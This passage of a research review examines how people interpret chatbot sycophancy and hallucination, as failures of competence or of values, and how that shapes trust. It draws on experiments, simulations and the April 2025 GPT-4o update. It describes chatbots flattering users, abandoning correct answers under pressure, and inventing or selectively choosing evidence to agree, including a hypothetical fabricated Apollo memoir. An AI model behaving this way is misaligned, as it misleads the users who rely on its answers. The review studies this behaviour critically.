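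| Judgment | Human, false statement | Robot, false statement | Human, accidentally true | Robot, accidentally true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ken lied | 92% | 92% | 75% | 64% |
| Ken intended to deceive | 83% | 85% | 97% | 78% |

The figures for intention follow from Kneer's published regression. When the statement was false, participants judged the robot's and the human's intentions almost identically. They also blamed both about equally. They were clearly more willing to see an intention to deceive in the human only when the statement was accidentally true.

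The participants may have meant this literally. Kneer mentions an earlier experiment on machines and "knowledge" in which people could choose a figurative version of the word, marked by quotation marks, but most did not. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes another experiment in which people attributed similar blame and mental states to a human, a group and an AI-driven robot.

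But Kneer told his participants what the robot believed, so his experiment shows only that people will call a machine a liar once they know it said the opposite of what it believed. When a chatbot invents a court case, nobody tells users what, if anything, it believed about the case, and the experiment doesn't show that they assume it believed otherwise.

Rao, Wu and Cai (2025), in *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, left participants to work out the speaker's intention themselves. The participants, 59 Mandarin speakers, read short dialogues. In one, somebody says they ate fried chicken all day, and the reply is "You ate so healthily!" About half the participants believed the replies came from a person, and the rest believed they came from an AI companion. For each reply that did not fit the context, participants later chose whether it was irony,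 misunderstanding, politeness or something else.

Participants attributed about 39% of the AI's ill-fitting replies to misunderstanding, compared with 15% of the same replies from a person. They saw irony in about 55% of the AI's replies and 70% of the person's. People were more likely to see an error when they thought the speaker was a machine, but they still usually saw the reply as intentional.

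This experiment is also relevant to flattery, because praise for somebody's diet after a day of fried chicken is unearned. Participants chose politeness, the option closest to flattery, for only about 3% of the AI's replies, compared with 9% of the person's, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. When praise is absurd, people may conclude that the chatbot has misunderstood them before they suspect it of trying to please. Real flattery is usually more plausible, and a user who receives it repeatedly has more reason to look for a motive.

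Not everyone assumes that a nonsensical reply is an error. Shoufan and Esmaeil cite a study by Rapp and colleagues in which novices often took such replies from language models as signs of independent behaviour and found them unsettling.

Describing AI in human terms seems to have little effect by itself on what people believe about it. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had Americans read articles about language models or recommendation systems. The articles either described how the models "think" and make decisions or described the same systems as mechanisms. Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility for various harms, such as a restaurant chatbot giving the wrong opening hours. The wording had no substantial effect on these rankings or on other opinions about AI. Articles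 warning of AI's dangers did change people's views, so the method could detect a shift. However, the study did not test the word "lie", and people who choose a word themselves may mean more by it than readers take from it.

When a user says a chatbot "lied", that is weak evidence that they suspect a motive. The people Zhan and colleagues interviewed had accepted the word "deceptive" for ChatGPT's answers, but when asked to explain, most denied that it had any intention. Users are more likely to mean "lied" literally when they believe the chatbot knew the truth.

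A follow-up question would help tell the two uses apart. *On the relationship between mind perception and social support of chatbots* contains a suitable task, in which a chatbot receives a gift it did not want and says it likes the gift. Participants judge whether the chatbot lied and explain in writing why it gave that answer, and raters look for mentions of thoughts, feelings or motives in the explanations. Researchers could replace the gift with a bad poem or an invented citation and compare the answers.

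### Which problem worries people more?

In Anthropic's interviews with Claude users, more than twice as many people raised concerns about unreliability as about sycophancy. Of those interviewed, 37% complained that unreliability gets in the way of good decisions, and 29% had experienced this themselves, including nearly half of the lawyers.

The gap may partly reflect how Anthropic defined its categories. Unreliability was broader than sycophancy and included hallucinations, other inaccuracies, fake citations and the burden of checking answers. If a chatbot agreed with a user's mistake and the user noticed only that the answer was wrong, the complaint would probably count as unreliability.

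Invented facts are also easier to notice than flattery. YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding* reports that only about 11% of people who use AI every day to find facts say they have never seen it hallucinate. But most of the students in Bo and colleagues' experiment did not notice the AI's sycophancy. Shoufan and Esmaeil suspect that students mention fake citations so often because anyone can check whether a paper exists, while advice about a personal conflict cannot be checked that way.

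The published quotations also differ in tone. A researcher in the United States complained about the answers, describing "a large, slow hallucination" of consistent, confident and subtly wrong ones. The American whose family problems Claude had misjudged complained about how Claude had treated them, saying that it "led me to believe" a false account. But a Brazilian employee in the unreliability category, who had needed photographs to convince an AI of its error, said it was like talking to "a person who wouldn't admit their mistake", which shows that someone can describe unreliability as a character flaw. Anthropic chose these quotations as illustrations, so they don't show how most people in either category talk.

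### When a chatbot invents a source to agree

Some replies are both sycophantic and hallucinated. Suppose a user asks whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and the chatbot correctly says it is not. The user objects that a teacher said it was. The chatbot apologises, agrees with the teacher, and cites an Apollo astronaut's memoir that does not exist.

The user could see this as a failure of competence. Chatbots also invent sources for people who have expressed no opinion, so the memoir may be an ordinary hallucination. The first answer may have been a lucky guess. Someone who thinks chatbots look up answers in a database would say the chatbot searched again, found nothing and made something up. Someone who blames prompts would say the objection confused it.

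There is also a good case for a failure of values. The chatbot gave the right answer first, and the user then offered only a memory from school, which is weak evidence. The memoir supports exactly what the user wanted to hear. The word "lied" is easier to take literally here, because the first answer gives the user some reason to think that the chatbot "knew" the truth, as Kneer's participants knew what Ken thought.

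Both explanations may be partly right. Models that give in to a user can often still identify the true statement, so they probably do not change position out of ignorance. But ignorance may help explain the invented memoir. No real source supports the claim, and a model that has already agreed with it may be unable to tell that a plausible title is made up.

The explanation a user prefers may depend on what they check. A user who looks for the memoir and cannot find it may decide that the chatbot is bad at references but still believe the teacher. A user who first learns that the Wall is not visible is more likely to ask why the chatbot abandoned a correct answer. A user who checks nothing will see no failure, because the chatbot seems to have accepted a correction and supported it with a source. Shoufan and Esmaeil warn that this kind of apology creates an illusion of learning, because the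 chatbot would use much the same words if the user had been right.

The user could ask the question again in several new conversations without mentioning the teacher. If the chatbot answers correctly each time, it is unlikely to be guessing. The user could then object with a different false claim, for example that only the Wall's towers are visible. If the chatbot invents a source for that claim too, this would be good evidence that it is sycophantically matching the user's opinion, but it would not show whether the developer intended it.

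## How does each reading change how far people trust and rely on AI?

When a chatbot overpraises a business plan, users who see a failure of competence should lose trust in it mainly on similar tasks, while users who see a failure of values should lose trust in its favourable answers on any subject.

This prediction rests mostly on research into trust between people. Researchers have measured how a chatbot's sycophancy, and warnings about it, affect trust and decisions. But in the experiments closest to the question, they did not compare how users respond when given different reasons for the same flattery.

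Trust also differs from reliance, which is what a person does with an answer. Bo and colleagues studied students who fixed faulty programs with a chatbot's help, and distinguished two mistakes in how they relied on it. Students over-relied on the chatbot when they acted on its confirmation of a mistaken idea, and under-relied on it when they ignored a helpful reply. A user who misjudges why a chatbot flatters could make either mistake.

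### An incorrect tax return

Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, tested whether the same failure damages trust differently when it is described as a mistake or as dishonesty. They asked 200 business students to play a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. The students watched a filmed interview in which the recruiter mentioned a rumour that the applicant, in her last job, had filed a tax return that understated a client's capital gains. In one version she had not known the tax rules, and in the other she had done it on purpose. She then either apologised and promised it would not happen again, or denied responsibility and blamed office politics.

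The students rated her on scales from 1 to 7:

| Accusation and reply | Integrity | Competence | Willingness to hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know the rules, apologised | 5.32 | 4.56 | 4.56 |
| Did not know the rules, denied it | 4.27 | 4.46 | 4.22 |
| Did it on purpose, apologised | 2.73 | 5.74 | 3.57 |
| Did it on purpose, denied it | 4.39 | 5.62 | 4.45 |

An apology helped somewhat when the applicant was accused of ignorance but did harm when the applicant was accused of dishonesty. The students also thought the applicant more competent when the accusation was dishonesty, presumably because someone who understates income on purpose must know the rules. Similarly, a user who believes a company tuned its chatbot to flatter can still believe the chatbot is capable.

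Kim and colleagues explain the result by an asymmetry that earlier psychologists had described. People assume that a competent person sometimes performs badly, through tiredness or lack of effort, but that an incompetent person cannot perform well. They therefore treat one success as good evidence of ability and one failure as weak evidence against it. But they treat a single dishonest act as strong evidence of dishonesty, because they assume that a dishonest person behaves honestly when it pays, while an honest person never cheats. By this logic, an apology for a mistake does little damage and promises improvement, while an apology for cheating confirms a dishonesty that later good behaviour can hardly disprove. Kurt Dirks, one of the researchers, makes the same point in Washington University's *Removing the shadow of suspicion*, saying that people give a breach of integrity more weight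 than any repentance that follows it.

The experiment tested only a consequence of this asymmetry. In a larger experiment, however, 444 students also read an official ruling on whether the applicant was guilty, and the reason for the failure made almost no difference to hiring once guilt was certain. When she was guilty and had apologised, willingness to hire her was 4.21 if the accusation was ignorance and 4.07 if it was dishonesty. When she was guilty and had denied it, the figures were 2.85 and 2.82. Whether she had told the truth about the failure mattered much more. One possible explanation is that the ruling used the word "malfeasance" in every guilty version, which may have made ignorance sound like dishonesty.

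A false denial also turned a competence failure into an integrity failure. Students who learned that the applicant had been ignorant of the rules rated her integrity at 4.60 if she had apologised for the failure and 2.62 if she had denied it, which is about the same as the rating for an applicant who admitted cheating.

In a pilot study, Kim and colleagues measured viewers' reactions before the applicant had replied to the accusation. Willingness to hire fell by 2.0 points after an accusation of ignorance and by 2.8 after one of dishonesty. Each accusation lowered both kinds of trust. Perceived integrity fell from 5.32 to 3.51 after the accusation of ignorance, and perceived competence fell from 5.57 to 3.68 after the accusation of dishonesty. The researchers suspect that, because the film stopped right after the accusation, viewers wondered what else was wrong. Chatbot users may generalise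 similarly, which would help explain why performance trust and moral trust so often fall together.

### Apologies from machines and their makers

Researchers often assume that people apply the same social habits to computers as to one another. Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024) rely on this assumption in *AI Apology*, their review of apologies by robots and other AI systems. They distinguish several kinds of mismatch between a system and its user. A clash of goals may lead to conflict, while a system that can do less than the user expected causes frustration and disappointment. The first roughly matches the values reading of sycophancy, and the second the competence reading.

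Early experiments found that an apology from a machine can repair trust, but the results were mixed. In one that Harland and colleagues cite, an apology made the system seem likeable again but did much less to make it seem intelligent again. This would be little use to someone who has caught a chatbot flattering them, because they doubt its answers and probably found it likeable already. Chatbots also apologise readily when a user objects to a correct answer, so their apologies are poor evidence that their behaviour will change.

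If users judge machines the way the students judged the accountant, they should forgive errors they attribute to inability. Most of the people Zhan and colleagues interviewed denied that ChatGPT deceives on purpose, but many Reddit users suspected a commercial motive behind its flattery. Users may therefore forgive invented facts more readily than flattery.

According to Fuoli et al., research on crisis communication has generally favoured apology for restoring a company's image, whereas experiments on trust between people favour denial when the accusation is deliberate abuse for personal gain. A developer can try to combine the two by apologising for flattery as a training mistake while denying that it wanted any. This should work well if users believe it. If they later learn that the developer did want it, the second experiment with the accountant suggests that they will punish the false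 denial as well as the flattery. This is an inference, since Kim and colleagues never had an applicant apologise for a mistake that turned out to be deliberate.

### Does distrust spread to other systems?

How far distrust should spread depends on which other systems share the cause of the sycophancy. A user who thinks one model is incompetent has no particular reason to doubt its rivals. Someone who blames the company has reason to doubt its other products, and someone who blames preference training has reason to doubt nearly every chatbot, because most developers train their models this way.

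Some general distrust of praise from chatbots is justified. Conlon and Schwardmann compared their own chatbot with 102 other models, and all 102 gave more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. But some models flatter much more than others, and a user who treats all chatbots alike would miss that difference.

People do not always blame everyone in a team for one member's error. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, had 157 people plan a course schedule in a simulated session with a human academic adviser. In some versions the adviser overlooked an invalid course, and either an AI assistant caught the error or the adviser corrected it alone. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule, but the error lowered trust in the adviser and willingness to consult the adviser again.

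Trust in the AI assistant stayed fairly stable, and participants did not trust it more for catching the mistake. They apparently judged the adviser they were dealing with and paid less attention to the system in the background. The experiment did not test how an AI system's own failure affects others, because the assistant never made a mistake.

### What is a flatterer's praise worth?

The two readings also imply different patterns of error. Suppose a plan has a 50% chance of being good, and an adviser correctly identifies 80% of good plans and 80% of bad ones, so errors are equally common in both directions. If the adviser praises the plan, the chance that it is good rises to 80%. If the adviser criticises it, the chance falls to 20%.

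Now suppose the adviser is a flatterer who praises 95% of good plans and 80% of bad ones. Out of 200 plans, half of them good, the flatterer praises 95 good ones and 80 bad ones. A praised plan therefore has a 95 in 175 chance of being good, or about 54%, which is hardly better than the 50% chance it had before. The flatterer criticises only 5 good plans and 20 bad ones, so a criticised plan has a 5 in 25 chance of being good, or 20%. This criticism is rare, but it is just as informative as criticism from the first adviser.

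The table shows what users with different beliefs about the flatterer would conclude from its verdicts. The flatterer is right about 57.5% of plans overall, so the table includes a user who has noticed this low score but thinks the errors are random.

| What the user believes about the adviser | Chance the plan is good after praise | Chance after criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time, with random errors | 80% | 20% |
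| Right 57.5% of the time, with random errors | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| Its verdicts are worthless | 50% | 50% |
| Praises 95% of good plans and 80% of bad ones (correct) | 54% | 20% |

The user in the top row trusts praise far too much. The user who dismisses every verdict is nearly right about praise but ignores useful criticism. The user who knows how often the adviser is wrong, but not in which direction, also ignores useful criticism, though to a lesser degree. This user holds a competence reading with the correct error rate, but would still go ahead with many plans that the adviser rightly criticised.

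To calibrate their trust well, users therefore need to believe an AI's criticism more than its praise. The values reading leads to this conclusion more naturally, since a flatterer has no obvious reason to criticise. But users can also reach it without suspecting a motive. Someone who thinks raters accidentally taught the model to agree will expect the same pattern of errors as someone who thinks the company wanted it to flatter.

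Repeated praise makes the difference larger. Suppose three advisers of the same kind judge a user's plan independently, and all three praise it. If their errors are random and each is right 80% of the time, the plan is about 98% likely to be good. If all three are flatterers, it is about 63% likely to be good. A user who mistakes flatterers for advisers who make random errors will become almost certain the plan is good on very little evidence.

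### Certainty without progress

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) show that this can happen even to a perfectly logical user who receives no false information. They treat sycophancy as a bias in the selection of data the user sees.

They imagine a user trying to discover a rule. After seeing some initial data, d₀, the user gives each possible rule, h, a probability, p(h | d₀). The user tells the chatbot one rule drawn from these beliefs. An unbiased chatbot would ignore it and supply an example from the real world, and enough of those would lead the user to the truth. A sycophantic chatbot supplies an example, d₁, that fits the rule the user named. If the user takes it for an unbiased example and updates correctly, then on average

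p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

On average, across all the rules such a user might name and all the examples the chatbot might give, the examples are exactly what the user's existing beliefs predicted, so they bring the user no closer to the truth. An individual user, however, sees each new example fit the rule they named and grows more confident in it, whether or not it is correct.

Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people with a number puzzle adapted from a classic psychology experiment. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule, which was that all three numbers must be even. They guessed a rule, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and received another sequence from a chatbot built on GPT-5.1, repeating this until they had made three guesses. Many people would guess "even numbers that go up by two". The sequence 8-10-12 seems to support this guess but fits the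 real rule equally well, whereas 2-8-14 would rule the guess out.

| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Every sequence in the first three rows obeyed the real rule. The ordinary chatbot performed about as badly as the one told to confirm people's guesses, and its users became slightly more confident even though nearly all of them were wrong. A fifth version was told to praise people's thinking enthusiastically but was not told which sequences to choose. Of its users, 11.8% found the rule, so praise did no obvious harm beyond that caused by the choice of examples.

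Random sequences are a demanding comparison because people rarely have access to unbiased examples. The experiment therefore shows that the chatbot was worse than ideal help, but not that it was worse than no help. People who received random sequences were also more likely to leave before giving a final confidence rating (16.1%) than those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed (1.8%). Batista and Griffiths do not report how participants thought the chatbot chose its sequences, although their theory depends on people assuming the choice was unbiased.

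### What if the user knows?

An obvious remedy is to tell users that chatbots are sycophantic. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, using a simulation with no human participants. A perfectly rational user and a chatbot discuss a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, for 100 rounds. In each round, the user gives an opinion and the chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. In an impartial reply, the chatbot reports one piece at random, while in a sycophantic reply it reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just given, inventing evidence if necessary.

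The researchers ran 10,000 conversations at each rate of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the wrong answer. For a user who believed every reply was impartial, this happened more often as sycophancy increased. Even one sycophantic reply in ten made a detectable difference, and when every reply was sycophantic, it happened in about half of the conversations. Replies invented at random also misled this user, but at every rate they did so less often than sycophantic ones. Random errors do not follow the user's opinion, so they don't keep reinforcing it.

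Chandra and colleagues then simulated a user who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimated from its replies how often it was. This user went wrong much less often. The remaining risk was greatest at moderate rates of sycophancy. When 60% or more of the replies were sycophantic, the sycophancy was easier to detect, and the user began to discount the replies. They cite an estimate that leading models are sycophantic 50% to 70% of the time, which is around the rate at which the simulated user began to detect it.

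Making the chatbot truthful reduced the danger for the trusting user, but the informed user lost some of the benefit of being informed. A chatbot that can report only true evidence can still choose the evidence that suits the user, which is harder to detect than fabrication. Selected truths misled the informed user more often than made-up evidence did. People who judge a chatbot by checking its facts would have the same difficulty, because every fact would be true.

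The simulated user calculates probabilities perfectly, which real people do not, so the simulation gives a best case in that respect. But the user also never consults anyone else, which makes the simulation too pessimistic.

### Better decisions from a biased adviser

In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment on decisions, the ordinary chatbot brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers asked to predict the outcome, 82.3% expected chatbots to push people further towards whatever they already wanted to do. In tasks with a right answer, such as working out a tax bill, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations.

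This happened even though 62% of the ordinary chatbot's arguments supported the user's leaning. People evidently learned something useful from the remaining 38%. In the more sycophantic version, the supporting share rose to 77% and the convergence fell to 0.03 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The balance of arguments predicted people's choices better than the amount of flattery did. This fits the number puzzle, in which the choice of examples did more harm than praise did.

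The results of the two experiments are compatible. In the puzzle, the chatbot could help only by supplying sequences that contradicted the user's guess, and the ordinary chatbot seldom did. In the decision experiment, the chatbot could also explain a rule or point out a drawback, which is useful even with too much encouragement.

Conlon and Schwardmann use a mathematical model to show how people could correct for sycophancy they expect. In the model, two users with opposite leanings consult a chatbot that has useful information but slants its answers towards each user's view. If both users correctly anticipate how much it slants them, they can subtract the slant and recover the information. For example, a user who knows that a chatbot marks every essay two points too high can take two points off.

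This works only if the chatbot's slanted feedback still differs between good and bad work. Even someone who knows exactly how the flatterer in the earlier example behaves learns little from its praise, because it praises 80% of bad plans in the same words as good ones. Knowing about sycophancy protects users from overconfidence, but it doesn't give them the information that the chatbot left out.

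Some evidence suggests that people learn to make the correction. Participants who used AI at least weekly converged more after talking to the ordinary chatbot than those who used it less, though frequent users may differ in other ways, such as being better at asking questions. Conlon and Schwardmann did not ask participants whether they expected the chatbot to take their side, or why it would. The reason doesn't matter in their model, because a user can subtract the slant without knowing whether it comes from poor training or a wish to please customers.

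### Warning labels

The most direct evidence on warning real users about sycophancy comes from *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. In this experiment, 2,610 people each discussed a real conflict with a sycophantic chatbot like the one in Cheng and colleagues' live chats. One group saw no banner, while the other three saw one above the conversation throughout. The second group's banner said only that the chatbot was AI. The third group's banner added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The fourth group's banner included both statements and said that this behavior harms people's relationships and well-being.

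Stating that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. The table shows the effects of the two sycophancy warnings, in standard deviations, compared with no banner.

| Measure | Warning about sycophancy | Warning about sycophancy and its harms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Performance trust | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Willingness to use the chatbot again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
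| Feeling in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Willingness to make amends | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

Both warnings lowered moral trust slightly more than performance trust, which is consistent with people seeing sycophancy as a failure of values more than of competence. But the researchers did not test whether the two effects differed, and the small gap could be chance. The banner also gave no reason for the behaviour. A reader could take "may agree with you even when you are wrong" to mean that the chatbot cannot recognise the error, or that somebody wants it to agree. A stronger experiment would show two groups the same conversation, explain the flattery to one as poor judgment and to the other as a commercial choice, and measure how far each group follows the advice.

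The warned participants thought slightly less of their adviser and were less inclined to return to it, but they did not clearly discount what it had told them about their own conflict. A small benefit from the labels is still possible. The researchers had decided in advance to call a label ineffective only if they could rule out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations, and they could not rule out an improvement of that size in participants' sense of being in the right for any of the labels.

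They offer several explanations for the gap between opinion and influence. The warnings did not reduce how understood and cared for people felt, and sycophancy may work through that feeling. People may also accept that chatbots flatter users in general but doubt that it is happening to them. Another difficulty is that to discount approval properly, users need to know roughly how often the chatbot approves of people who are in the wrong, and a banner saying it "may" do so does not give that rate. The simulated user worked out the rate over 100 rounds using evidence of known reliability, while the participants had only eight exchanges about a quarrel in which nobody could tell them who was right.

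Training may do more than a label, because it can change what users ask. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) had 60 people with little chatbot experience rank items for imaginary survival situations. Participants ranked the items alone, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o and then submitted a final one, twice before training and twice after. Everyone watched a video introducing sycophancy. Half then learned general tips for writing clear requests, while the others learned to leave their own assumptions out of a request, ask for criticism and demand evidence.

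The training against sycophancy did not significantly improve final rankings compared with the general tips. GPT-4o kept recommending participants' wrong choices about as often as before. It did become less likely to put a wrong item in exactly the position the participant had given it, with odds about a quarter of what they would otherwise have been. Some of this improvement may be a return to normal, because the chatbot had copied this group's rankings more closely to begin with. Both groups had watched the video about sycophancy, so the experiment did not test whether the warning itself helped.

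Koyuturk and colleagues add that a chatbot may repeat a user's choices because words already in the conversation become more likely to appear again, without any tendency to please. If so, part of what looks like flattery is a technical weakness. Users would still have the same reason to ask for the chatbot's ranking before showing it their own.

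## What fixes do users want, and do they want one at all?

Users' explanations for flattery call for different fixes. If the chatbot that praised a plan to post subscribers a new phone case every month cannot judge business plans, its user needs a more capable model, or at least a warning that its opinions on business are unreliable. If the company set out to please its customers, a more capable model might only flatter them more skilfully. The company would have to change what it rewards in training, tell users when the chatbot is adapting to them, or let outsiders check the chatbot. Users who blame the prompt can write a better one, and those who valued the encouragement may not want a fix.

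Researchers have rarely asked users to choose among these fixes. The evidence comes from what people say they want from AI in general, which chatbots they prefer after trying them, and how they react when a company changes one.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* reports that users noticed the model agreeing with them on all kinds of subjects, even when it should have objected. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a more serious case, in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, which ChatGPT supplied. OpenAI had decided by Sunday 27 April that the model was misbehaving, so it changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. The restoration took about a day.

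Critics disagreed about what kind of failure this was. Willison (2025), a software developer, called it a "bug in ChatGPT's personality", which suggests an accident that engineers can repair. A user in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, rejected the company's claim that it had been improving the model's personality: "That's not refinement. That's manipulation." The user also complained of "no accountability" and wanted to know how the model's behaviour changes from day to day. Fixing the bug will probably satisfy people who see it as one, but those who see manipulation have reason to want more than the old model back, because the company could do the same again.

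In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the model's replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". Its second explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that several reward signals score the model's answers during training, and that the update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

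OpenAI also had a chance to stop the release. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but its standard test results looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests that a model had to pass before launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model on the strength of the users' approval, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

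OpenAI's two posts describe both a technical mistake and a poorly chosen objective. The mistake was combining several changes without a test that would have caught their joint effect. The objective was users' approval, which one of those changes made more influential in training and which also decided the launch. Neither post supports the stronger accusation that OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to flatter people, and its published guidelines for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy. But OpenAI came close to admitting a milder fault in its values, that it cared too much about whether users liked the answers.

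OpenAI's promised fixes addressed both problems. The company committed to testing for sycophancy before each launch and to blocking launches over bad behaviour even when users' ratings were good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people tire of, but long-term satisfaction is still a measure of approval, so someone who stays happy with a flattering adviser for years would count as a success.

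When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users made the opposite complaint, that the new model was colder and that they had lost something like a companion. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days, but retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests.

The protests do not show that users had changed their minds about flattery. The protesters wanted back a version without the April update, which OpenAI had removed months earlier, and they may not be the same people who had complained in April. Some of what they missed was probably warmth or a familiar manner. The Reddit users who valued validation also distinguished GPT-4o's support from mere compliments. Still, a company that makes its chatbot less sycophantic can expect some customers to feel that they have lost something.

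### Asking for truth

When people describe the AI they want, they mention truthfulness most. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed answers that 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries gave to an earlier survey, PRISM. The survey asked them to imagine instructing an AI model how to behave and to describe the traits it should always have. Truthfulness appeared in 49% of the answers, and the next most common category, which covered helpfulness, friendship and love, appeared in 23%. A further 18% of respondents objected to AI that is biased or pushes users towards an opinion.

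Most of the people who asked for truthfulness simply wanted AI to be "factual", "correct" or "accurate", so these figures don't necessarily show strong demand for less sycophancy. A chatbot can be inaccurate because it doesn't know the answer. One respondent wrote, "If you do not know an answer, don't make one up", which would reduce invented facts but do little about unearned praise. The researchers counted honesty as a separate value, and only 9% of respondents asked for it. Many people may therefore have wanted accuracy more than candour.

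Respondents also had different ideas of truth. Some wanted expert consensus, some wanted every side of a question, and a few wanted unpopular views that they thought AI was suppressing. A chatbot that gave the expert consensus could look biased to those who wanted the unpopular views.

Others openly asked for comfort. One wanted AI to "validate why I may feel certain ways", and another thought "a false compassion would go a long way". The second person wanted compassion they knew would be insincere, so exposing the insincerity would fix nothing for them. Of those who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57% wanted it and 33% rejected it.

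The answers were short and show what came to mind first. People may not mention a trait they take for granted. The survey also predates the GPT-4o update, so fewer people would have been thinking about sycophancy.

Ibrahim and colleagues asked more directly about validation. They had 228 people describe a personal situation and rate how important various kinds of support would be from someone close to them or from an AI system. People wanted emotional support and validation much more from those close to them, by 0.77 and 0.64 standard deviations, but valued practical advice about equally from both. Yet when other participants tried three chatbots, a majority chose to continue with the sycophantic one, which suggests that many people like getting validation from a chatbot even though they may not go to one for it.

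### Disliking the accuracy-first assistant

Naveed and Fain compared how a chatbot behaves under pressure with how people rate it. They instructed their accuracy-first version of GPT-5.4-mini to correct users directly, change its position only when given a genuine reason, and skip unnecessary praise. The table compares this version with the other three. The first two columns come from automated tests, the third from the 200 participants who discussed policy questions, and the last two from a separate study in which 198 people wrote emails.

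| Version | General knowledge | Right answer after repeated pressure | Discussions that lowered the user's confidence | Words added to the email | Gain in email quality (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 53.0% | 81.9% | 13.9% | 14.7 | 0.34 |
| Unmodified | 54.3% | 59.6% | 3.6% | 8.9 | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 7.0% | 6.7 | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 9.7% | 8.8 | 0.24 |

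The accuracy-first version was by far the best at sticking to a correct answer, but the people who discussed policy with it liked it least. On 5-point scales, they rated it 0.78 points lower than the unmodified version for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. Its average satisfaction rating was still 3.76, well above the midpoint, but a company that chose its default version by user ratings would choose a different one.

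It doesn't follow that people prefer wrong answers. The participants discussed matters of opinion, so they never saw what they would lose in accuracy. The instructions also changed both the chatbot's manner and its willingness to disagree, and Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they cannot tell which change people disliked.

The email study gave participants a better chance to see a benefit. They drafted a complaint about the wrong headphones and another about noisy neighbours, then revised each draft after at least two rounds of feedback. Users of the accuracy-first version added significantly more words than users of the mildly sycophantic one, but an AI grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails. The tasks may have been too easy for blunter feedback to matter much.

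In a third experiment, people preferred a chatbot that agreed with them, although those who used one that challenged them felt they had learned more. Hall and Hart published the experiment in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026, and Lee (2026) describes the results in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It Is People Who Choose AI That Agrees"). The 438 participants each discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their view, one that challenged it, or a popular model with its ordinary settings. Those with the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more willing to use it again. Those with the challenging chatbot wrote longer and more developed replies.

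The ordinary model had much the same effects as the validating one. Participants had only one conversation, on one kind of problem, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone made a better decision. Even so, the result shows that people can find a chatbot instructive without wanting to talk to it again, a difference that a single satisfaction score would miss.

### Would a more capable model help?

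Naveed and Fain's results suggest that making a model more capable may not stop it from flattering users. All four versions they tested used the same underlying model and had similar general knowledge, but their accuracy under pressure differed greatly because their instructions set different priorities.

Newer models may be less sycophantic if their developers work on the problem. TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) describes research from the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M in which repeated objections led chatbots to endorse obvious falsehoods, such as a flat Earth. The University of Cincinnati says AI companies have made substantial changes since the research.

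Verification tools suit invented facts better than praise. When a chatbot praises a business plan, the tool has nothing to look up. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar on chatbots that give false information. People trusted the chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when it was wildly wrong, and verification tools helped make them more sceptical.

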